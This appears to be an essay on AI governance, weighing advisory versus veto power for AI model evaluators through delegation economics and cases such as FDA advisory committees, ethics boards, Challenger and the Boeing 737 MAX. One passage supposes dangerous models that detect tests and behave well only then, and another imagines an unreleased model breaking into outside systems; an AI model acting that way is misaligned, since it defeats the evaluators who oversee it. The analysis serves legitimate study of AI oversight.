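The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An evaluator who only advises may have real authority if the official she advises has three staff and 40 models to review, because he will sign most of what she puts in front of him. An evaluator with a legal veto has formal authority but little real authority if she sees only what the developer shows her.

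Aghion and Tirole argue that giving a subordinate formal authority takes some control from the superior but gives the subordinate more reason to gather information, because her work is less likely to be wasted. If a veto led the first evaluator to work harder, so that she passed only 10% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the public would gain 760 instead of 710. This is a reason for binding power even when the official's aims are sound.

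The power to decide may also change what an expert chooses to learn. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Inga Deimen and Dezső Szalay model an expert who investigates before a decision. If she will make the decision herself, she learns what serves her own aims. If she has to persuade someone else, she may do better to gather information useful to both of them. An evaluator with a veto could test only for danger, while one who had to convince an official might also find out how many patients the model would help. The two effects work in opposite directions, and neither has been measured for AI evaluators.

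### Several reviewers

A legislature might give more than one body the power to stop a release. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared hierarchies, where a project needs everyone's approval, with polyarchies, where any one approval is enough. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), added committees that decide by an agreed number of votes. The structure matters because people make two kinds of error, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones, and a rule that reduces one tends to increase the other.

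Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, as the first evaluator did. The table compares the results when reviewers make mistakes independently with the results when they all reach the same verdict half the time because they rely on the same test.

| Rule for release | Safe models released, independent errors | Dangerous models released, independent errors | Safe models released, half shared | Dangerous models released, half shared |
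|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, each with a veto | 81% | 4% | 85.5% | 12% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 99% | 36% | 94.5% | 28% |
| Majority of three | 97% | 10% | 94% | 15% |

If the reviewers' errors are independent, giving a second reviewer a veto over the 1,000 models stops 16 more dangerous models but also 81 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about five times as much harm as a safe one does good. Letting a majority of three reviewers decide stops more dangerous models and fewer safe ones than a single reviewer does, though it takes three times the staff. Two vetoes are better than a majority of three if the harm is more than about 23 times the benefit.

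The laws and bills that split power between evaluators and a second body work like the rule that lets either reviewer approve a model. That rule suits a government that mainly fears blocking good models.

Shared errors reduce the value of extra reviewers. When half the verdicts are shared, two reviewers with vetoes let through 12% of dangerous models, three times as many as with independent errors, and the second review still costs as much. If reviewers always agreed, every rule would give the same result as a single reviewer. Models that recognise tests are likely to cause shared errors. If one dangerous model in ten detects every test and behaves well, adding reviewers who rely on those tests cannot reduce the share of dangerous models released below 10%.

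Reviewers may also behave differently when they share the power to approve. Sah and Stiglitz take each reviewer's error rates as given. Garfagnini and colleagues set out to address that limitation, and found that an expert who leans towards acceptance becomes less careful when someone else must also approve, because the other person may catch the mistake. If two reviewers relaxed until each passed 40% of dangerous models, together they would pass 16%, hardly fewer than one careful reviewer would.

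### Where the assumptions fail for AI

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can lie without penalty and nobody can check what she says. An AI evaluator can often prove her point, for example by handing over a working exploit, and she may lose her accreditation if she is caught exaggerating. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds that once the penalty for misreporting is large enough, advice can beat delegation however far apart the two sides' aims are. The argument for binding power is therefore weak for AI abilities that an evaluator can demonstrate. It is stronger for her estimate of a rare disaster, which nobody can check, but that also makes the estimate the hardest evidence on which to base a claim to authority.

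The official in the model knows exactly how far the evaluator's aims differ from his. In practice, he may not know whether she leans towards caution or towards the developer that pays her. Garfagnini and colleagues note that uncertainty about an expert's bias can make advice better than delegation even when the decision is on a sliding scale. They also cite work showing that either can be better when the expert has only partial information, as people testing an AI model from outside normally do.

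An evaluator's report usually has several readers, some of whom take it literally. Ottaviani shows that if a share *p* of readers see through exaggeration, the expert can overstate by *b*/(1 − *p*), where *b* is the gap between the decision she prefers and the one that is best for the readers. With a gap of 0.1 and half the readers taking the report literally, she overstates by 0.2. Readers who see through the exaggeration subtract 0.2 and learn the exact truth. The others follow the report as written and lose 0.04, four times what they would lose if she made the decision herself. Publishing a report for both officials and the press could therefore inform the officials better but mislead other readers.

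The official can also hear from the developer, which wants fewer restrictions than the evaluator does. In theory, a decision-maker can get honest reports from two informed advisers with opposed aims by following the reports when they match and otherwise doing something both advisers dislike (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*). This requires both advisers to know the truth. Honest experts' estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten, so the official would punish them for disagreeing in good faith.

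Squared losses penalize too much restriction and too little equally. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the two mistakes are very different, because the official can loosen a restriction next month but can't get the weights back. A cautious evaluator with binding power then does less damage than squared losses imply, as long as someone reviews her restrictions later.

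## What happened where experts held advisory or blocking powers

In the economists' models, advice serves the public well when the official receiving it has sound aims, and binding power helps when the official doesn't. Several older fields have tried both. American drug regulators take advice from panels of outside scientists, and ethics boards can block medical research on people. NASA's engineers first advised on launches and later gained formal authority, and Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. The NASA and Boeing cases are famous because people died, so they show how an arrangement can fail but can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

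### Advice to the drug regulator

Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a new drug, it can ask an advisory committee to review the evidence. The committee is made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists. It meets in public and usually votes, but the vote is not binding. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives the FDA commissioner "sole discretion" over any matter a committee considers. The agency also chooses whether to call a meeting and which questions to ask, so the committees don't have a full right to be heard.

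The US Food and Drug Administration usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 409 meetings of the human drug committees from 2010 to 2021 and compared the votes with the agency's actions as of November 2022. The agency's actions matched the votes in 262 of 298 cases (88%). It had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that a committee supported and 20 of the 60 that a committee opposed.

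These figures make the FDA look more lenient than its advisers, but an earlier study found the opposite. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The agency went against 22% of the recommendations and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. One reason for the difference is that the earlier study followed each product for only a year, so it missed later approvals. Another is that committees vote yes much more often than no, which gives the agency more chances to be stricter than to be more lenient. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the agency was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, so it rejected the two kinds of advice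 at similar rates.

The later approvals are harder to interpret. Among drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. A company can produce new evidence in 700 days, so many of the approvals that followed an unfavourable vote didn't really overrule the committee. But the agency rarely asked the advisers to review the new evidence. Six drugs got a second vote after the first went against them, and all six won it.

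An 88% match also doesn't measure influence, because an adviser who only predicted the agency's decisions could match them just as often. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA may organise meetings to favour the decision it already wants. It can appoint temporary members for a particular meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings, in which temporary members made up half of the voters. Their majority view matched the agency's decision in 87.5% of meetings, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the study gives little reason to think that the FDA picks temporary members to get the decision it wants.

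In a commentary quoted in RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter argues that the FDA seems to be asking what is preventing a drug's approval right now, rather than whether to approve it. If so, an advisory committee's no vote serves more to identify what needs fixing than to reject the drug.

#### Aduhelm

The best-known case of the FDA overriding its advisers is Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company stopped two large trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Later data made one look successful, and the FDA and Biogen began to study the results together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, draws on more than 500,000 pages of documents and counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive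 email exchanges between the two in a year. Their joint briefing document for the advisory committee underplayed objections from the FDA's own statisticians.

In November 2020, ten of the committee's 11 members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked, and the other was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug through a different pathway, accelerated approval, which requires only that a drug be reasonably likely to help. It did so because Aduhelm reduced amyloid plaques in the brain. Three committee members resigned in protest. According to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the health department's inspector general, the FDA never asked the committee to vote on accelerated approval.

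Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, then limited coverage of Aduhelm to patients in certain studies, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. A committee with a veto would have prevented the approval, but it isn't certain that the veto would have been right, because Biogen ended the trial meant to settle whether Aduhelm worked. A later trial confirmed that lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, helps patients, so the officials' reliance on amyloid clearance looks less reckless now than in 2021.

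Overriding experts can also weaken later advice. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, although its own review team and a committee majority of 8 to 6 found the evidence inadequate. It later approved three similar drugs, and a reviewer of one of them doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Such cases seem to be uncommon. The HHS Office of Inspector General found serious concerns about 3 of the 24 drugs it examined, even though it had chosen 10 of the 24 because people had already complained about them.

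#### The committees in 2025 and 2026

An advisory power is useful only while officials want advice. The FDA's drug advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings in 2025. The agency went against three of those votes, approving two drugs that committees had opposed and rejecting one that a committee had supported. Between 2020 and 2024, it went against 16% of votes. Seven votes are too few to prove that the rate rose, since at the old rate three or more disagreements would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

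The drop in meetings is clearer. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering abandoning meetings on individual drugs because they were redundant and took too much work. No committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to Manalac (2026), in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*. This pause required no change in the law. A consultant quoted in the article also blames staff shortages, turnover among the agency's leaders and tighter limits on advisers with industry ties.

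FDA advisory committees met more often after Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. In June a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had refused to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In late July another panel voted 10 to 3 for Replimune's melanoma treatment, although the FDA's reviewers had called its main trial "not interpretable". It also voted 9 to 3 against Capricor's cell therapy (BioSpace, *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*). The agency approved Replimune's treatment in August, according to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*. It appears to have refused Capricor's on 20 November, but the source for this, Heffernan's (2026) *KXCO's Model Books Are Three for Three on FDA Decisions*, is a page that exists mainly to advertise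 stock picks. On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members.

Reviving an advisory committee doesn't guarantee that its advice will be reliable. Also in July, a narrow majority of a panel on pharmacy-made drugs supported lifting restrictions on four peptides, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had championed. Fidler (2026) notes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that nobody had rigorously tested the peptides for their proposed uses. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

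The comparison with AI has a serious limit. The FDA's advisers report to an agency that must approve a drug before it can be sold, whereas an AI evaluator's report goes to a developer that is free to launch, or to an official who has to act to stop the launch. The advisers also discuss their evidence mostly in public, while AI evaluators may have to keep theirs secret.

### Ethics boards with the power to block research

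American scientists need approval from an institutional review board for most medical research on people. Congress made these boards a condition of federal health research funding in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. Government doctors in that study had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

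A study can't start until the board approves it. University or hospital officials can veto a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected. Federal rules set no deadline for the board's decision. The FDA's own review of new drug trials has the opposite default, allowing a trial to begin 30 days after the company files its plan unless the agency puts it on hold.

Boards also decide how much risk is acceptable by judging whether the risks to participants are reasonable given the expected benefits. But under the regulations, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. If a virologist's experiment is safe for the volunteers but its results might help somebody make a weapon, the board should not weigh the second danger, which is the kind AI evaluators worry about most.

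#### Delay and inconsistency

Lee Green and colleagues submitted the same low-risk study for review at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs sites and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Dealing with the boards took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. This was one study in one health system, but the proposal was the same everywhere, so the differences came from the boards.

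Boards can also be inconsistent about dangerous research. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, made up a risky surgical gel and sent three private boards a plan to test it on people. Two boards rejected the plan, and the third approved it unanimously. Private boards charge the companies whose research they review, so a board known for rejecting research may lose customers. Three boards are too few to show how common the problem is, but the test shows that a board with full power to block research can still approve a study of a fake product.

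Since 2020, federal rules have required most studies that span multiple American sites to use a single ethics review board. Researchers no longer need approval from dozens of boards, but the change also removes the chance that a second board will catch the first one's mistake.

#### Harm prevented

The evidence that institutional review boards protect people is much weaker than the evidence that they cause delay. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. The studies described how boards work and how much they vary, but did not establish how well they protect participants. In 2023 the GAO was still urging federal agencies to work out how to measure that protection.

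It is hard to measure how well research ethics boards protect volunteers, because almost all the relevant research goes through a board, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Serious injuries are also rare, and nobody observes the ones that a board prevents. Failures are easier to see. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that a Johns Hopkins board had approved.

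Deaths from delay are nearly as hard to see. Whitney and Schneider (2011) proposed estimating them by multiplying the lives a treatment saves each year by the time that review adds. If a treatment will save 1,000 people a year and review delays it by three months, about 250 people die waiting. The estimate assumes that a delay at the start of a trial delays doctors' adoption of the treatment by the same amount, and it leaves out any benefit of the review.

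Board members have reason to be cautious whether or not caution does more good than harm. After Roche's death, federal officials suspended most federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins, but officials don't suspend a university's research because its board was slow. AI evaluators with the power to block deployments would probably face a similar imbalance, since reporters can name the people harmed by a model the evaluators approved but not the patients who would have benefited from one they blocked.

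### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's technical authority

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas had got past some of the seals. NASA managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and during it one manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

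The engineers could only advise, but their company, Thiokol, had something close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior NASA manager on the call, had said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the President, concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the argument. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

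Better advice might also have changed the outcome. The engineers concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear effect of temperature, but including the undamaged flights would have revealed one. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Using only data available before the launch, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. With a veto, an engineer can stop a launch over a well-founded worry that she can't yet prove, instead of having to persuade people who want to launch.

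But a veto over that launch would not have corrected the earlier mistakes. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan drew on archival records and found that engineers as well as managers had accepted O-ring damage on flight after flight. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers who had come to accept the damage would not have vetoed those flights.

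The shuttle is also a rare case in which competing risk estimates can be checked against a long record. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The record took the programme's full 30 years to accumulate, and 14 people died in the two losses.

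#### What NASA adopted

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters that reported to the agency's head, but many safety staff elsewhere still depended on the shuttle programme for funding. On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but mission managers turned them down. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been expected to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe.

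The Board called for an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would do more than advise, because programme managers could no longer waive a safety requirement to meet a launch date.

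NASA adopted a softer version. It first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, it moved much of the authority to the engineering organisations of its field centres, with separate channels for safety and health. NASA's rules require these technical authorities to agree that a remaining safety risk is acceptable, the programme manager to formally accept it, and the people who will bear it to consent. Disputes go up the chain of command and can reach the administrator.

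Griffin used that final say in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. He overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither official appealed, and Discovery returned safely. One safe flight doesn't prove him right, since even a flight with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would usually succeed. Unlike in 1986, the person who took the risk had heard the objection and had to answer it in public.

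NASA's arrangement would be hard to copy for AI. Astronauts know the danger and can refuse to fly, while the strangers whom an AI model might endanger have no such choice. NASA was also checking its own launches, so its head could change who reported to whom. An AI developer that adopted the same structure could undo it just as easily.

### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the work to qualified people outside government. From 2009 Boeing ran an internal unit that checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. It had about 1,500 members, and just over 40 FAA staff oversaw them. Within their delegated areas the members could withhold approval, a stronger power than any FDA adviser has, but Boeing employed and promoted them.

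The FAA relied heavily on this unit for the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that by late 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. When sensors gave false readings, MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

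The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's report of September 2020, for which investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of documents. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Certification relied on pilots responding within about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the agency did not. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act at low speed. Key FAA engineers didn't learn how much it had changed, so they could hardly use their power to address the danger.

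The committee also found evidence of pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA's own specialists were independent of Boeing, but when they asked for better protection of the rudder cables against engine debris, their managers sided with the company.

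In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials had this estimate and full power to ground the aircraft, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software because they thought that warning pilots had made the risk acceptable for the time being.

#### The reforms

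Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can be fined. The Act still lets the FAA delegate work to companies. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

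In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to interfere with certifiers or retaliate against them. Managers could still affect certifiers' pay, for example. In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them every other week, with the FAA issuing them in the weeks between. Fatal crashes are so rare that nobody can yet tell from the accident record whether the reforms work.

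Like any inquiry into a disaster, the House investigation is limited because it examined a failure and not the many aircraft that delegated certifiers had approved without trouble. Its lessons still apply to AI. The FAA delegates certification because the manufacturer's staff know the product best, and outside evaluators want to work inside AI companies for the same reason. Unlike Boeing's certifiers, METR's evaluators at Anthropic don't work for the company they evaluate, so it can't promote or dismiss them, but they have no power to withhold approval.

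### What varied with power, incentives and information

| Experts | Power | Who employed or chose them | What went unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | Advice | The agency they advised | The FDA never asked about accelerated approval for Aduhelm |
| Ethics boards | Approval | The research institution, or a private firm that researchers paid | The regulations exclude long-range effects |
| Thiokol's engineers | Advice | A company that depended on NASA | Top officials never heard the objection |
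| NASA's technical authorities | Required agreement, which the administrator could override | NASA, largely outside the programmes they checked | In 2006, nothing comparable: the administrator heard the objections |
| Boeing's certifiers | Delegated approval | Boeing | The FAA never learned of the simulator test |

Whether experts could block a decision or only advise on it determined what happened after an open disagreement. The FDA could approve Aduhelm and NASA could launch Discovery over their experts' objections, but no university could run a study that its ethics board had rejected. The kind of power experts held also affected which mistakes were most visible. Critics of the FDA and NASA point to decisions to go ahead despite a warning, while critics of ethics boards point to good research that started late or not at all.

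The power to block a decision didn't determine whether experts objected. The three boards in the GAO's test held the same legal power, but only two rejected the dangerous study. Boeing's certifiers could have withheld approval, and Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch, but the certifiers and Thiokol's engineers worked under managers who wanted to satisfy a customer or keep a project moving. NASA's first safety reform left much of the safety staff's funding with the programme they were supposed to check, and 17 years later the Columbia investigators had to call again for the staff to be independent.

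Information mattered whether experts could block a decision or only advise on it. A veto would not have helped FAA engineers who didn't know how MCAS had changed, and even an advisory warning might have saved Challenger if it had reached the officials in charge.

None of these cases isolates the effect of giving experts the power to block. When NASA changed its experts' power, it also changed funding, reporting lines and leadership at about the same time. The GAO's test comes closest to holding power constant, but it involved only three boards. The cases are therefore better evidence of what can defeat a blocking power than of how much good one does. A legislature that gave AI evaluators a veto, but let developers hire them and decide what they could see, would repeat much of the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

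## What makes an expert regulator legitimate and keeps it independent

A legislature that wanted to avoid Boeing's arrangement could put its evaluators in a public agency, so that developers didn't choose or pay them. But nobody elects an agency's staff, so the agency needs some justification for giving orders. A President or an industry that dislikes its findings may also try to control it.

### Why anyone should obey an unelected agency

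James Landis, who had served on the Federal Trade Commission and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave the classic defence of expert agencies in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He thought modern industries had become too complicated for Congress and the courts to supervise. Legislators can't rewrite a statute whenever an industry changes, and judges see only the disputes that someone brings to them. An agency can study one industry all year. Landis wanted it to write rules, enforce them and settle disputes, so that it could act on what it learned. The argument fits AI well, since companies release models every few months and people keep finding new ways around their safeguards.

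But this shows only that an expert agency is useful, and Estlund would still ask what makes the experts boss. Landis also assumed that experts would run the agency. Justice Neil Gorsuch attacks that assumption in his concurrence in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). His example is William Humphrey, a former congressman who joined the FTC in 1925. Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and perhaps his close ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated. One bad appointment doesn't refute Landis, but he came to share some of the worry. In a 1960 report for President-elect John F. Kennedy, he complained about delays, poor appointments and regulators who had drifted towards an industry's point of view after dealing with its representatives every day.

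A more modest view is that an agency only carries out the legislature's instructions. The legal scholar Richard Stewart described this as the "transmission belt" model in *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975). If Congress set a risk limit, an official who blocked a model above it would be applying Congress's decision, and a developer that thought the limit too strict could ask Congress to change it. This justifies only the decisions that the instructions settle. Congress told the FTC to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the commissioners have had to decide much of what that means. FRONTIER's "material" risk would similarly need to be interpreted.

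Other defenders of agencies point to how they make decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and explain the final version. Courts can reject a poor explanation. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned regulators' decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because they hadn't explained why they didn't simply require airbags. People who lose under such a system can at least see the reasons and contest them. Anthropic couldn't do that when Lutnick restricted Fable 5, because he gave no reasons.

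Public comment works better for setting a risk limit, which can take a year, than for deciding within days whether a particular model exceeds it. Participation is also uneven, because developers can pay lawyers to answer every paragraph of a proposal, while the future victims of an engineered epidemic don't know they will be victims. And agencies don't have to follow the comments they receive, as Mulligan points out, so the chance to comment can't by itself justify giving the agency the final decision.

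### Tucker's conditions for an insulated agency

Paul Tucker, a former senior official at the Bank of England, doubts that expertise justifies giving an agency power. He argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that if politicians lack only knowledge, experts could publish advice and let the politicians decide. He thinks the best reason to give experts power, and protect them from politicians, is to commit a country to a policy that most people support. For example, a government may promise low inflation and then push interest rates down before an election, so the promise is easier to believe if an independent central bank sets rates.

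Slides based on his book of the same name, Tucker (2023), in *Unelected Power*, give three conditions for handing a policy to an insulated agency:

1. The public broadly agrees on the purpose.
2. Politicians have trouble committing themselves to it.
3. The agency won't have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

Tucker adds precepts for how the agency should work, starting with a clear objective that the legislature sets after public debate and that outsiders can monitor. Suppose Congress created an AI authority that could block the release of any highly capable model.

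Hardly anyone wants a disaster that kills 10,000 people, but people disagree about how much medical benefit they would give up to make one less likely, and even about whether the danger is real. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An authority that could act only against the risk of mass casualties would come close to meeting the condition that people agree on its purpose. A general duty to make AI safe would be more like environmental policy, which Tucker contrasts with the more settled goal of financial stability.

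AI releases clearly meet the condition about commitment, because a developer has less reason to pay for safeguards if it expects officials to back down once hospitals are waiting for its model. Developers also want a commitment that officials won't use a safety power to punish them for something else, as Sexton suspected in the Fable 5 case. A precise statute could provide part of both commitments, but someone would still have to judge whether each model complied.

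The authority could meet the condition about values only if Congress decided how much risk was acceptable. Otherwise, the authority would have to weigh patients against possible victims itself. Even with a limit set by Congress, it would still make smaller choices, such as how to treat doubtful evidence and whether to hold one company's model for three months, which would help that company's rivals. Drug regulators make such decisions all the time, so such decisions probably don't count as big ones.

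An AI authority's objective is harder to monitor than a central bank's. A central bank with an inflation target gets new figures every month, but an AI authority with a risk limit of 1 in 5,000 could allow far more risk for decades without anyone noticing. At 40 releases a year, it would take about 80 years to collect the 3,270 disaster-free releases needed to choose confidently between the evaluator's and developer's estimates in the imagined case. Tracking smaller events, such as broken safeguards, would expose an incompetent authority, but it wouldn't show whether a competent one was too strict or too lenient about catastrophes.

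Two other precepts are easier to satisfy. In *Tucker, Paul*, a review of the book, Baltensperger (2019) explains that an agency must set out the principles that guide its discretion, so that people can see its policy is systematic. An AI authority could publish its method for combining conflicting risk estimates without publishing the details of an exploit. The law should also make clear what happens when an agency could help contain a crisis but has reached the limits of its mandate. For instance, if an authority over public releases learned that a developer's unreleased model was breaking into outside systems, it could pass the case to an official with temporary emergency powers, such as those FRONTIER would give the Commerce Secretary.

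According to Tucker, keeping a policy under political control is sensible if no insulated agency could meet the conditions, but wastes a chance to serve the public better if one could. On that view, Congress should set the risk limit itself and could let an insulated authority apply it, provided Congress found a good way to monitor the results.

### What American courts allow

Creating such an agency has become harder in the United States. The Supreme Court's June 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its legal authority, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

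*Loper Bright* matters whenever an AI law depends on a vague word, such as FRONTIER's "imminent". If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model over a danger six months away, a judge would decide whether that danger was "imminent", and could reject the Secretary's reading even if every AI expert in government agreed with it. But courts still defer to agencies on questions of fact, so the judge would probably respect a well-supported finding that the risk was 1 in 1,000. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term, as FRONTIER does with "substantial modification". The ruling therefore takes little authority from evaluators, whose expertise mostly concerns facts, and it gives Congress another reason to state the acceptable risk as a number.

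*Trump v. Slaughter* affects who controls the agency. After President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, the Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress could protect such commissioners from dismissal without cause. Dozens of independent agencies came to rely on that ruling. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority held that an agency uses the President's executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them, so he must be free to dismiss its leaders.

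A federal commission that could block AI releases would almost certainly come under this rule. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence, and supporters of AI licensing often cite nuclear regulation as a precedent. A new AI agency could not appeal to historical tradition as the Federal Reserve can. On the day of the ruling, the Court also upheld job protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

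The Supreme Court left more room for bodies that only investigate and inform, because it said that not every office Congress creates holds executive power. Congress may therefore be able to give legal protection from the President to a government evaluator that tests models, publishes its findings and refers dangers to someone else. That isn't certain, since the majority declined to define the limits of executive power, and Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. If the distinction holds, a government evaluator with a veto over deployments could not have that protection.

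Congress could not easily avoid the problem by giving the veto to a private IVO. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set binding wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2025 the Court accepted a private company's role in running a telecommunications subsidy programme, but the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. An IVO that refers dangers to the Commerce Secretary is easier to defend in court than one that can block a release itself.

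Congress can still make it harder for a President to dominate a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate confirmation for more officials, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. If the President's party held a one-seat majority, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other party.

For AI, the effect of such requirements would depend on whether models needed the commission's approval to launch. If models could launch unless the commission objected, a President who wanted none blocked could fire enough members to stop it from acting and leave their seats empty. If every model needed approval, the same tactic would keep them all off the market.

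### CAISI in 2026

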